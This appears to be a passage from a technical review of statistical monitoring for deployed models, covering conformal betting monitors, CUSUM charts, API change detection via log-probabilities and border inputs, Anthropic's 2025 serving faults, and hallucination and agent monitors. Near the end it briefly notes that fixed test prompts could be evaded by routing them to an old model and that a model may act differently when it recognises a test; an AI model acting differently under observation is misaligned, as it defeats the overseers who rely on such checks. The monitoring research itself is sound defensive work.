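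A risk tolerance counts a change as harmful when it raises the average loss by more than a set amount, whether or not the forecasts stay calibrated. In the hospital's winter, the Brier score rises by 0.034 although every forecast is correct, which would eventually set off an alarm with a tolerance of 0.02 but not with one of 0.05. Conversely, the test misses any change that leaves the average loss the same.

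### Conformal p-values and betting

Prinster, Han and colleagues (2025), in *WATCH*, try to remove the effect of an input shift from the monitor. They start with a score for how badly the model predicted each case, such as the size of its error. The new case's score is pooled with those of labelled calibration cases, and its conformal p-value is the share of scores in the pool that are at least as large as its own, with ties broken at random. Suppose nine calibration patients had errors of 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 9 days in their predicted length of stay, and the new patient's error is 7.5 days. Two of the ten scores are larger and the new score ties with itself, so the p-value is random between 0.2 and 0.3.

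If the cases are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely, these p-values are independent and uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. Any change that affects the scores, even a harmless one, makes them non-uniform. Suppose half the calibration cases come from group A, with errors spread evenly from 0 to 2 days, and half from group B, with errors spread evenly from 0 to 4 days. An error of 3 days then has a p-value of about 0.125. If group B grows to 90 per cent of patients, 22.5 per cent of new cases have errors of at least 3 days. Small p-values become too common, even though the predictions for each group are as good as before.

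Weighted conformal p-values correct this by weighting each calibration case in proportion to the density ratio w(x). Here the weights are 0.2 for group A and 1.8 for group B, which gives an error of 3 days the correct p-value, 0.225. In practice the ratio is unknown, so Prinster and colleagues estimate it by training a classifier to distinguish old inputs from new ones.

The monitor then combines the p-values through an imaginary series of bets. A bettor starts with wealth of 1 and, before seeing each p-value, chooses ε from −1, 0 and 1. The wealth is then multiplied by

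1 + ε(p − 0.5).

With ε = −1, a p-value of 0.1 multiplies the wealth by 1.4 and a p-value of 0.9 multiplies it by 0.6. If the p-values are uniform and independent, the factor averages 1 whatever ε the bettor chooses, so the wealth is a martingale, meaning that its expected next value is its present value. An inequality that Jean Ville proved in 1939 limits the probability that the wealth ever reaches c times its starting value to 1/c. An alarm set at 100 times the starting wealth therefore has at most a 1 per cent chance of ever going off falsely. With ε = −1, fourteen p-values of 0.1 in a row would reach that level. The actual strategy spreads the wealth over the three choices of ε and moves it between them.

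The null hypothesis is that the relation of outcomes to inputs is unchanged and that the estimated weights correctly describe the input shift. A second monitor scores only the inputs, using each case's distance from its nearest neighbours. When it detects a shift, the main monitor begins to estimate weights. An alarm from the input monitor alone suggests a shift that the weights can correct. If both monitors raise an alarm, the likely cause is an input shift too extreme to correct. An alarm from the main monitor alone points to a concept shift.

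In tests with brightened photographs, the weighted monitor raised no alarm at mild or moderate changes but raised one at the strongest. But the weights depend on the classifier that estimates them. In one artificial example, logistic regression could not separate the old inputs from the new, and the monitor raised an alarm at a shift that caused no alarm when a neural network estimated the weights.

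Prinster and colleagues also measured how many cases it took to detect harmful concept shifts under two kinds of false-alarm guarantee. For each guarantee, they compared against a method from Podkopaev and Ramdas, applied with zero tolerance to how often the model's prediction ranges missed the true outcome.

| Dataset | Weighted betting, at most 1% chance of ever a false alarm | Risk test, same guarantee | Weighted betting, average run length of 20,000 | Risk test as change detector, same guarantee |
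|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical expenditure | 115.8 | 536.6 | 102.1 | 111.3 |
| Bike sharing | 190.0 | 602.5 | 155.6 | 154.3 |
| Superconductors | 173.2 | 802.9 | 142.8 | 192.9 |

Betting detected changes three to five times as fast under the first guarantee. Under the second, it had a clear advantage only on the superconductor data, and the difference on bike sharing was well within the margin of error. But it ran much faster, taking 0.7 seconds on the medical data compared with 82 seconds for the change detector. Unweighted betting took 114.8 cases on the medical data, so the weights did not cause the faster detection. Betting has an advantage partly because it uses the exact size of each error and can detect any change in the distribution, including an improvement, whereas the risk test records only whether a range missed the outcome and has to show that misses have become more common.

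In the first four versions of their paper, Prinster and colleagues stated that weighted p-values are independent for any data distribution if the weights are correct. They corrected this in the fifth version by adding a condition called bag sufficiency, which means that each new observation may depend on which values came before but not on their order. They found that the condition was missing while using the AI model Claude Opus 5 to review their theory.

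The counterexample has three observations, each 0 or 1. The first two are fair coin tosses. The third is 1 if they are 0 then 1, 0 if they are 1 then 0, and another coin toss if they are equal. Every p-value is uniform by itself, but the second gives information about the order of the first two observations, which helps to predict the third. A bettor who uses this information gains 8.3 per cent on average in the rounds where they bet, although the null hypothesis is true, so Ville's limit no longer applies. Independent cases with a shift in their inputs satisfy the new condition, and the experimental results remain valid.

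Another gap arises because the software, once the weights are in use, compares every new case with the same fixed calibration set. The p-values therefore share that set's random errors and are not independent. The guarantee then requires either a fresh calibration set for each case or a set so large that its scores match the true distribution. A rough calculation suggests that the gap is small with a large set. With a constant bet of ε = 1, the test statistic grows in the long run only if the average p-value is too high by about 0.04. With 1,000 equally weighted calibration cases, the typical error in that average is about 0.01. Very unequal weights increase this error by making the set effectively smaller, and errors in the weights add to it.

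### Never a false alarm, or rarely one

Limiting the chance of ever raising a false alarm to 1 per cent is much stricter than requiring an average run length of 20,000. A chart with that run length has about a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm in its first 1,000 cases, and it will certainly raise one eventually.

The stricter guarantee slows detection, especially when a change comes late. The monitor has to spread its 1 per cent false-alarm probability over an unlimited number of future cases, so the share for each later case shrinks towards zero and the evidence needed for an alarm keeps growing. A betting monitor's wealth can also fall during a long quiet period and then has to recover, as a plain sum does without Page's reset.

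Prinster and colleagues obtain the weaker guarantee with the Shiryaev–Roberts procedure, which amounts to adding a new bettor with wealth of 1 at every step. While the null hypothesis holds, no bettor gains or loses on average, so the expected total wealth after t steps is t. If the alarm is set to go off when the total reaches c, the average time to a false alarm is therefore at least c steps. A threshold of 20,000 guarantees an average run length of at least 20,000.

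The choice of guarantee depends on how disruptive a false alarm is and how much traffic the model gets. At an average of one false alarm per 20,000 cases, a hospital with 20 patients a day would have one about every 2.7 years, which is a minor nuisance. A service that scores 1,000 responses a day would have one about every 20 days. If an alarm automatically shuts down a product, the stricter guarantee may be worth the delay. For a fixed period, such as a one-year contract, the guarantee used by Feng and colleagues lies between the two.

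| Design | Null hypothesis | False-alarm guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Calibration CUSUM (Franck and colleagues) | Each event happens with its forecast probability | Constant chance at each step, which sets the average run length |
| Score-based CUSUM (Feng and colleagues) | At each forecast level, the risk without treatment is unchanged | Chosen chance over a fixed period, if the reference sample is large |
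| Risk test (Podkopaev and Ramdas) | Average loss has risen by no more than the tolerance | Chosen chance of ever a false alarm, or an average run length if tests start at every step |
| Weighted betting (Prinster and colleagues) | Outcomes relate to inputs as before, and the weights describe the input shift | The same two options |

### Reading the alarms together

Combining monitors can narrow down the cause of a change, though no single monitor can identify it. The input monitor compares new inputs with those from the reference period. A residual monitor, such as the calibration CUSUM, charts observed minus predicted values. The fixed-input test reruns the model on the same stored inputs and compares the outputs with earlier ones, so new traffic and changed outcomes cannot affect it.

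When winter changes the hospital's mix of patients, the input monitor may raise an alarm within days, but the residual monitor takes about seven weeks on average to detect even a doubling of the odds, mostly because outcomes arrive late. An operator who sees only the input alarm should therefore wait at least that long before concluding that the forecasts are still accurate, and longer if a smaller change would matter. Running three monitors can also produce up to three times as many false alarms as running one, so a single alarm may be false.

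When an input monitor raises no alarm, this shows only that the recorded inputs look the same, so the monitor would miss the closure of the home-care service. In the table, "yes" means the monitor has raised an alarm.

| Inputs | Residuals | Fixed inputs | Most likely explanation | Other possibilities to check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | No | No important change | A change too small or recent to detect, or one that the residual does not measure |
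| Yes | No | No | Harmless input shift | Outcomes still missing; errors that cancel between groups |
| No | Yes | No | Concept shift | A new automated judge; changed treatment or labelling; an input that nobody records |
| Yes | Yes | No | Input shift towards cases that the predictor handles badly | A concept shift at the same time; compare residuals on familiar inputs |
| No | No | Yes | Model change with no measured harm | Harm that the residual does not measure; outcomes still missing |
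| No | Yes | Yes | Model change that affects results | A concept shift at the same time; rerun the old version if it is available |
| Yes | No | Yes | Input shift and model change, with no measured harm | Users adapting to the new model; opposite effects that cancel |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Model change, with an input shift that may be a response to it | Separate causes; compare old and new versions on both old and new inputs |

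## What trials on language models show

In August 2025, three faults in Anthropic's serving software began to make its deployed Claude models give worse answers, although nobody had retrained them. The first fault appeared on 5 August, but the first fixes came only on 2 September. In the worst hour, on 31 August, one of the faults affected 16 per cent of requests to Claude Sonnet 4.

### Why ordinary checks missed the faults

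InfoQ (2025) lists the causes from Anthropic's own account:

- A routing error sent some Sonnet 4 requests to the wrong servers.
- A misconfiguration corrupted the generation of tokens, from 25 to 28 August for Opus 4 and 4.1 and until 2 September for Sonnet 4.
- A bug in a compiler, the software that translates a model's program for a particular chip, disturbed the choice of tokens in Haiku 3.5 for almost two weeks.

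Anthropic, quoted in Willison (2025), said its evaluations did not capture the decline that users reported, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Privacy controls also limited engineers' access to conversations that users had not reported. Each fault had different symptoms on different hardware, so the complaints did not point to a single cause. As late as 12 September, Anthropic added Opus 3 to the affected models in its public incident log, *Model output quality* (2025).

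The faults also began small. *A postmortem of three recent issues*, a summary of Anthropic's report, states that the routing error affected 0.8 per cent of Sonnet 4 requests until a load-balancing change on 29 August sent more traffic to the wrong servers. Suppose an operator scores a random sample of all answers, and misrouted answers score one standard deviation lower on average. With 0.8 per cent misrouted, the overall mean falls by only 0.008 standard deviations. By Siegmund's formula, a CUSUM tuned to that shift, with one false alarm per million scores, needs about 82,000 scores to detect it. With 16 per cent misrouted, a CUSUM tuned to the larger shift needs about 660. A separate CUSUM for the wrong servers would need only 24 if all their answers were affected.

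### Log-probability tracking

An operator who keeps sending the same prompt removes input shift by design.

In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) send the single letter "x" as a prompt, request one token of output, and record the log-probabilities of the most likely tokens. Most services that support this return log-probabilities for between 5 and 20 tokens. These values vary slightly with the hardware and with what else the server is processing, so testing for exact equality would raise constant false alarms.

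The test instead compares averages. It takes ten old responses and ten new ones, and computes

S = (1/n)·Σ |āᵢ − b̄ᵢ|,

where āᵢ and b̄ᵢ are the average log-probabilities of token i in the old and new responses, and n is the number of different tokens. If one token's average moves from −0.70 to −0.75 and another's from −1.20 to −1.05, S is (0.05 + 0.15)/2 = 0.10. To judge whether this is unusual, the test shuffles the 20 responses into two random groups of ten many times. The p-value is the share of shuffles in which S is at least as large as the observed value.

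Chauvin and colleagues tested the method on 290 altered versions of five small open models. They retrained some versions briefly, deleted weights from others and added noise to the rest. They measured success by the AUC, the probability that a changed model gets a higher test statistic than an unchanged one. The AUC was 0.92 for log-probabilities, 0.88 for accuracy on 100 algebra questions and 0.67 for an established method that compares the text of responses. The test could detect a single step of ordinary retraining. LoRA retraining, which trains a small set of added weights, was much harder to detect. In one model, a single ordinary step moved the weights about 3,000 times as far as a LoRA step.

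They then monitored 189 endpoints, each one model at one provider, every hour for more than four months. An hourly test at the 5 per cent level would have raised about 440 false alarms a year on each unchanged endpoint. They used a much stricter rule, which compared the latest 24 responses with the previous 24 and reported a change only if S exceeded 1.0 and was at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average.

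This rule flagged 37 suspected changes, or 0.86 per endpoint per year. All but three involved open-weight models, whose users might expect the weights to stay the same. No provider confirmed a change. Two did not reply, and two would not give details, although one of them said it makes changes regularly. The number of false alarms among the 37 is therefore unknown. The rule is also insensitive to slow drift because it compares neighbouring days.

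### Border inputs

Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) found that only 23 per cent of the endpoints they could reach on OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many providers, returned log-probabilities. In *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, they therefore developed a test that needs only the output tokens. It uses border inputs, which are prompts where two or more tokens tie as the most likely next token.

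A case with two tokens explains why ties help. Let Δ be the difference between the tokens' logits, the raw scores from which the software computes probabilities. At temperature T, the first token has probability p = 1/(1 + exp(−Δ/T)). If an update changes Δ by a small amount ε, p changes by about p(1 − p)·ε/T. A single draw has a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)), so the ratio of signal to noise is

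√(p(1 − p))·ε/T.

At a tie, p is one half and the ratio is ε/(2T), which grows without limit as T approaches zero. For example, changing Δ from 0 to 0.02 moves p from 0.5 to 0.505 at a temperature of 1, but to 0.88 at a temperature of 0.01. If one token is ahead, p(1 − p) shrinks much faster than T, and the ratio falls to zero. Chauvin and colleagues prove the same contrast for any number of tokens and almost any direction of change in the weights.

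Exact ties for the most likely token should almost never occur, but rounding and small variations between servers produce many in practice. To find prompts that cause them, called border inputs, the researchers sent each of up to 2,000 one-token prompts three times at temperature zero and kept those that gave more than one answer. They found at least one border input on 78 per cent of 131 endpoints.

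In theory, the test can raise an alarm whenever a token appears in only one of the two samples. If two tokens are equally likely, three new draws all give the same token with probability 2 × (1/2)³ = 25 per cent, so a single prompt would raise far too many false alarms. In practice, the researchers use five prompts, with 50 reference draws and three new draws for each. They average the total variation distance across the prompts, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between old and new token frequencies.

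This test detected altered versions of nine open models with an AUC of 0.90, and 0.87 even after a single step of retraining. The best competitor that used only output tokens reached 0.61 at a similar cost. Hourly monitoring at GPT-4.1's prices would cost $2.20 a year. Log-probability tracking would cost $0.14 a year for one request an hour, or about $1.40 for ten new responses an hour.

The researchers also tested 53 endpoints daily for 23 days. They counted a change when the average distance stayed below 0.5 for at least four days and then above 0.5 for at least four more. Eight endpoints met this condition. One provider's public change log confirmed that one of the eight changes was the replacement of a Mistral model with a different, larger one. The log may also explain two others. The four-day rule suppresses isolated false alarms, but it means every detection takes at least four days.

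### From repeated tests to a CUSUM

In their log-probability paper, Chauvin and colleagues mention CUSUM charts as a possible next step. The operator would keep one reference sample fixed, compute S for each new batch of responses, and standardise S against a reference period. Because S is an average of absolute differences, its mean is above zero even when nothing has changed, and only the upper sum is needed.

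If S is roughly normal with the same spread before and after a change, an AUC of 0.9 corresponds to a shift of about 1.8 standard deviations. A single test with a 1 per cent false-alarm rate would detect such a change about 30 per cent of the time. A CUSUM with k = 0.5 and h = 9.65 would detect it after about eight tests and raise a false alarm every 100,000 tests on average. With hourly tests, that is a delay of about eight hours and a false alarm about every 11 years for each endpoint. An operator watching 189 endpoints would get a false alarm about every three weeks.

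These figures assume independent tests. Server load affects the log-probabilities and probably follows a daily cycle, so the operator should check for correlation between tests over at least 24 hours. The AUC averages over large and tiny changes, and the tiny ones would take much longer to detect.

Border inputs give an even simpler chart. With five prompts and exact two-way ties, let N be the number whose three new draws all agree. While the model is unchanged, N has mean 1.25 and standard deviation 0.97, so the standardised residual is (N − 1.25)/0.97. If an update breaks all five ties, N is always 5 and the residual is 3.9, so a CUSUM with k = 0.5 and h = 5 crosses its threshold at the second test. If the update breaks only one tie, the mean residual is 0.77 and detection takes about 16 tests. The operator should set the threshold by simulation, because N is skewed and real ties are not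 exactly equal.

### What fixed prompts miss

A test prompt reveals a fault only if it reaches the faulty part of the system. While the 2025 routing error affected 0.8 per cent of requests, a batch of ten test requests chosen at random would have had an 8 per cent chance of including a misrouted one. That chance may have been lower if the router treated short test prompts differently from ordinary requests.

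A later case at Anthropic shows the problem more clearly. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes three changes in March and April 2026 that made its coding assistant worse:

- The company lowered the default amount of reasoning.
- A bug repeatedly deleted the model's earlier reasoning in any session that had once been idle for more than an hour.
- A new instruction in the system prompt limited the length of answers, and later tests linked it to a 3 per cent drop on one evaluation.

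The underlying model service was unaffected, so one-token prompts sent to it would not have detected the problems. The same prompts sent through the coding assistant would still have missed the deletion bug, because a new session has no earlier reasoning to delete. Anthropic reports that its evaluations and internal use did not reproduce the problems at first. An operator can detect more of these problems by running a few long scripted sessions that include idle periods, but these cost far more than one-token prompts.

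Chauvin and colleagues argue that most realistic changes to a model alter so many weights that the effect shows up in the first token of the reply to any prompt. They name exceptions, such as a setting that makes answers end sooner. A provider could also evade the test by recognising the monitoring prompts and sending them to the old model. Varying the prompts makes this harder, but each new prompt needs its own reference sample.

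A model may behave differently when a prompt looks like a test, which neither trial examined. A change in the weights would probably still alter the token probabilities, but fixed prompts that measure refusals or honesty would record only how the model behaves under test. Its behaviour towards users could then change without affecting the chart. Detecting such a change requires data from live traffic.

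### Monitoring within one conversation

A monitor that follows a single conversation has little data, and the early turns may be a poor baseline. *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (Şenol, 2026) tested such monitors on simulated 100-turn dialogues. In each dialogue, a model had to track, for example, a budget or the stock in several warehouses. A program computed the correct answer at every turn.

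When the models saw the full conversation, their accuracy fell from about 60 per cent in the first five turns to about 10 per cent after turn 20. Accuracy also fell when the questions never got harder. No part of these dialogues could serve as a period of normal operation, because the decline began at the first turn. A baseline taken from other dialogues would not help, because they declined in the same way. A change detector cannot find this permanent weakness, but an operator can find it by measuring accuracy at each turn before deployment.

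To test the detectors on real changes, Şenol replaced the conversation history with a correct summary of the current state. Accuracy then stayed high until the questions became harder at scheduled turns. The CUSUM monitored average correctness over the last 20 turns, using rules Şenol had developed on GPT-4o-mini. With those rules unchanged, it detected the change within 33 turns in 6 of 18 drifting dialogues for Llama-3 70B and 1 of 18 for Gemma 3 12B.

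Part of the problem was that the monitor's design prevented any alarm before turn 40, although some changes came at turn 34. The monitor needed 20 turns to fill its window and then ignored the next 20 averages. In a later reanalysis, Şenol ran a CUSUM on the individual turns and took the baseline from turns 1 to 30. The thresholds again came from GPT-4o-mini.

| Model | Original CUSUM on correctness | Fixed-baseline CUSUM on correctness | Fixed-baseline CUSUM on coherence |
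|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | (used to develop the rules) | 13 of 18 | 5 of 18 |
| Llama-3 70B | 6 of 18 | 14 of 18 | 5 of 18 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1 of 18 | 15 of 18 | 8 of 18 |

The fixed baseline detected many more changes, but the thresholds did not carry over reliably. For Llama, the correctness chart raised false alarms in 3 of 12 dialogues that had no change. This chart needs the right answer at every turn, which a deployed system rarely has. Coherence, which measures whether consecutive steps of an answer contradict each other, needs no right answers, but it detected fewer than half the changes, usually later.

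Other measures that don't require knowing the right answers were misleading. With the full history, GPT-4o-mini's accuracy fell from 61 to 8 per cent, while the similarity between its repeated answers rose from 0.94 to 0.98. Once a model gets an early number wrong, it can reason consistently from that number for the rest of the conversation.

Şenol also calculates how far accuracy must drop to be detectable in a single window. If accuracy starts at 80 per cent, a test on 20 turns with a 5 per cent false-alarm rate has an 80 per cent chance of detecting a drop of about 24 percentage points. Dividing the false-alarm rate among 67 turns raises the required drop to 38 points. In simulations with the actual detectors, the drop had to be about 50 points, but the scheduled changes lowered accuracy by only 10 to 30 points.

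### An innovation for agents

Or (2026), in *Kalman-Inspired Runtime Stability and Recovery in Hybrid Reasoning Systems*, borrows the tracking filter's vocabulary for an agent that searches for evidence over 30 steps. The agent's current state is a vector x̂ that represents what it expects to find, and the retrieved passage becomes another vector y. The innovation is

ν = 1 − cos(x̂, y),

which is 0 when the vectors point the same way and 1 when they are at right angles. The monitor squares ν, divides it by a constant from normal operation, and averages the last three values. It raises an alarm when this average exceeds the 95th percentile from normal episodes.

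This is closer to a moving average of the NIS than to a CUSUM, since evidence older than three steps has no effect. The innovation is also almost always positive, so its mean is not zero even when the agent works perfectly. Or's paper describes the filter as a conceptual model and reports no check of whether the innovations are white.

The trial used 120 episodes based on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require evidence from several passages. From the fifth step on, the search tool received a query from a different question. The monitor detected the fault in 79 per cent of episodes, after an average of 7.8 steps. This result is hard to judge because there is no false-alarm rate for complete undisturbed episodes. If the 95th percentile refers to individual steps, then in a normal episode with 28 three-step averages, 1.4 of them would exceed it on average.

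A simpler agent, which kept adapting to whatever it retrieved, met the alarm condition in only 7 per cent of its episodes, although its tool had the same fault. As its state moved towards the irrelevant passages, the innovation shrank and the agent drifted away from its original question. The same happened to the tank filter when it adapted to a faulty thermometer. The other agent limited how far its state could move after an alarm, so the mismatch stayed detectable, but it returned to normal operation after only 3 per cent of detected faults.

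### Detecting the start of a hallucination

Some monitors work within a single answer, treating each token as an observation. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (Itkin, 2026) treats the first hallucinated token as a change point. The data come from RAGTruth, a collection of model answers in which people marked unsupported passages. The next token is hallucinated about 0.4 per cent of the time after a faithful token and 91 per cent of the time after a hallucinated one, so a hallucination lasts about 11 tokens on average.

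Itkin describes each token with 33 measurements, including its log-probability and signs of contradiction with the source text. These measurements provide an estimated 3.5 nats of evidence per token for distinguishing hallucinated tokens from faithful ones. With one false alarm every 100 tokens, Lorden's bound on the average detection delay is ln 100/3.5, or about 1.3 tokens.

The detectors were much slower. The best one used a recurrent network, which carries information forward from earlier tokens, to estimate the probability p̂ that each token is hallucinated. A CUSUM then added up ln(p̂/(1 − p̂)) minus an allowance.

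| Detector | Average delay when it detected the onset | Share of onsets detected |
|---|---|---|
| Linear score for each token | 30.8 tokens | 31% |
| Nonlinear score for each token | 17.9 tokens | 40% |
| Recurrent network with a simple threshold | 13.4 tokens | 30% |
| Recurrent network with a CUSUM | 11.5 tokens | 24% |

The CUSUM had the shortest delay but also missed the most onsets, so part of its speed may come from detecting only the easier ones. If each miss counts as a delay until the end of the answer, the average delay rises to between 56 and 66 tokens. Itkin finds that most of the improvement over the linear detector came from scoring each token better. Accumulating the scores shortened the delay by about 4.5 tokens.

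The network's score provides only 0.78 nats per token of the 3.5 available, which raises the predicted delay to (ln 100)/0.78 = 5.9 tokens. The observed delay is longer still, at 11 tokens, because neighbouring scores have a correlation of 0.94, while the prediction assumes independence. The usual correction for correlation overshoots, predicting about 126 tokens, because it assumes detection times far longer than 11 tokens.

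The permitted false-alarm rate, one per 100 tokens, is also very high for a product. Answers in this collection average about 120 tokens, so a monitor that keeps running would raise more than one false alarm per faithful answer on average. Allowing only one per 10,000 tokens would double the predicted delay to 11.8 tokens, longer than the average hallucination.

### Monitoring across a deployment

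An operator can also pool many conversations to check whether the service is worse this week than last week, which provides more data at each step. In Şenol's simulations, a detector needed a 50-point drop in accuracy with one dialogue, 20 points with six dialogues and 10 points with 18. When Şenol combined the real dialogues in groups of six, a CUSUM on correctness detected all three kinds of scheduled change in both Llama and Gemma. But each model had only two groups without a change, and the CUSUM raised a false alarm on one of Gemma's. It raised none on Llama's, but two groups are too few to rule out a true false-alarm rate of up to 78 per cent.

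Pooling cannot make up for a score that does not respond to the harm. Şenol also replayed completed sessions on short mathematics tasks as a single stream. After 48 sessions, the stream switched to sessions in which the model could see its own earlier replies, which lowered GPT-4o-mini's success rate from 90 to 69 per cent. The best monitor tested detected the switch only 6.7 per cent of the time, barely above the 5 per cent false-alarm limit. Coherence and similarity between answers tended to rise after the switch.

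If the operator does not know which score will reveal a change, the monitor can learn one. Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting*, use bets, like the conformal monitor, but train a classifier during monitoring to distinguish recent data from older data. Before each new item X arrives, the monitor fixes a classifier f and a bet size λ. The return is

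r = f(X) − (average of f over a calibration set),

and the total wealth becomes

Mₜ = (1 + Mₜ₋₁)(1 + λr).

The added 1 is the stake of a new bettor who joins at every step, as in the Shiryaev–Roberts procedure. If the wealth is 9, λ is 0.5, f gives the new item 0.9 and the calibration average is 0.4, then r is 0.5 and the wealth rises to 10 × 1.25 = 12.5. As before, the wealth that triggers the alarm determines the guaranteed average run length, provided the calibration set is large enough.

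The classifier may change at every step, but the operator must choose it without looking at the calibration set. Otherwise it could learn random quirks of that set and win bets when nothing has changed. Zhou and colleagues prove the guarantee only for independent data and in the limit of a large calibration set. In their tests without a change, 30 calibration items were enough to keep false alarms at or below the intended rate. But the average output of a fixed classifier over 30 items has a standard error of 0.18 standard deviations, so keeping false alarms very rare probably requires more items.

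Researchers tested the method on restaurant reviews, bird photographs and clinical notes. In the reviews, the share that mentioned a restaurant's atmosphere rose from 52 to 88 per cent. The fastest monitor used a language model to suggest yes-or-no questions about the reviews, and soon found one about atmosphere. It detected the change sooner than a monitor that the researchers had set to track atmosphere from the start, because their description of the topic did not match the numerical representation of the reviews very well.

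The clinical trial used notes that an AI system had drafted for rheumatologists, and the doctors' edits to them, from the 60 days before and after a known model update. All the adaptive monitors detected the update faster than the fixed ones. Answers to the suggested questions showed that doctors restructured the notes less often and removed less unnecessary text after the update, and many of the doctors also reported these improvements. The alarm was therefore correct that the system had changed, but it had changed for the better.

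Harmless input shifts, such as reviews mentioning atmosphere more often, also trigger this monitor. The operator can use it to learn what has changed, but needs a residual or an outcome to judge whether the change is harmful.

### The case for sequential monitoring, and for changing baselines

Xie argues that statistical process control should become a standard layer of deployed language-model systems. Xie proposes recording whole interaction histories, scoring them for a property such as calibration or refusal behaviour, and running a change detector on the scores. An alarm might lead to human review, a fallback system or the suspension of one feature. Xie adds that after an alarm, operators may have to withdraw and rebuild guarantees that were calibrated before it.

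The 2025 faults support the need for such monitoring, and the fixed-prompt trials show that one part of it already takes few resources. The conversation trials support Xie's point that answers depend on earlier ones, but they also show how much this dependence reduces the information in a conversation. If one early mistake spoils the rest, a hundred turns contain much less information than a hundred separate conversations. Xie's article presents no trial, so it does not establish how large a change a monitor of live conversations could reliably detect.

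Xie cites *Control Charts for Multi-agent Systems* (Helm, Priebe and Duderstadt, 2026) for the argument that fixed baselines may be inadequate when agents learn, drift or face inputs that adapt to them. For example, an agent might learn to finish a task with 8 tool calls instead of 12. A chart with its baseline frozen at 12 would raise an alarm after every reset, even if the agent's work had improved.

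The adaptive agent in Or's trial shows the danger of a baseline that simply follows the agent. It is safer to freeze the baseline for a quantity that learning should not make worse, such as the share of tasks that fail an independent check. The operator can then update the baseline for tool calls after reviewing the new behaviour.
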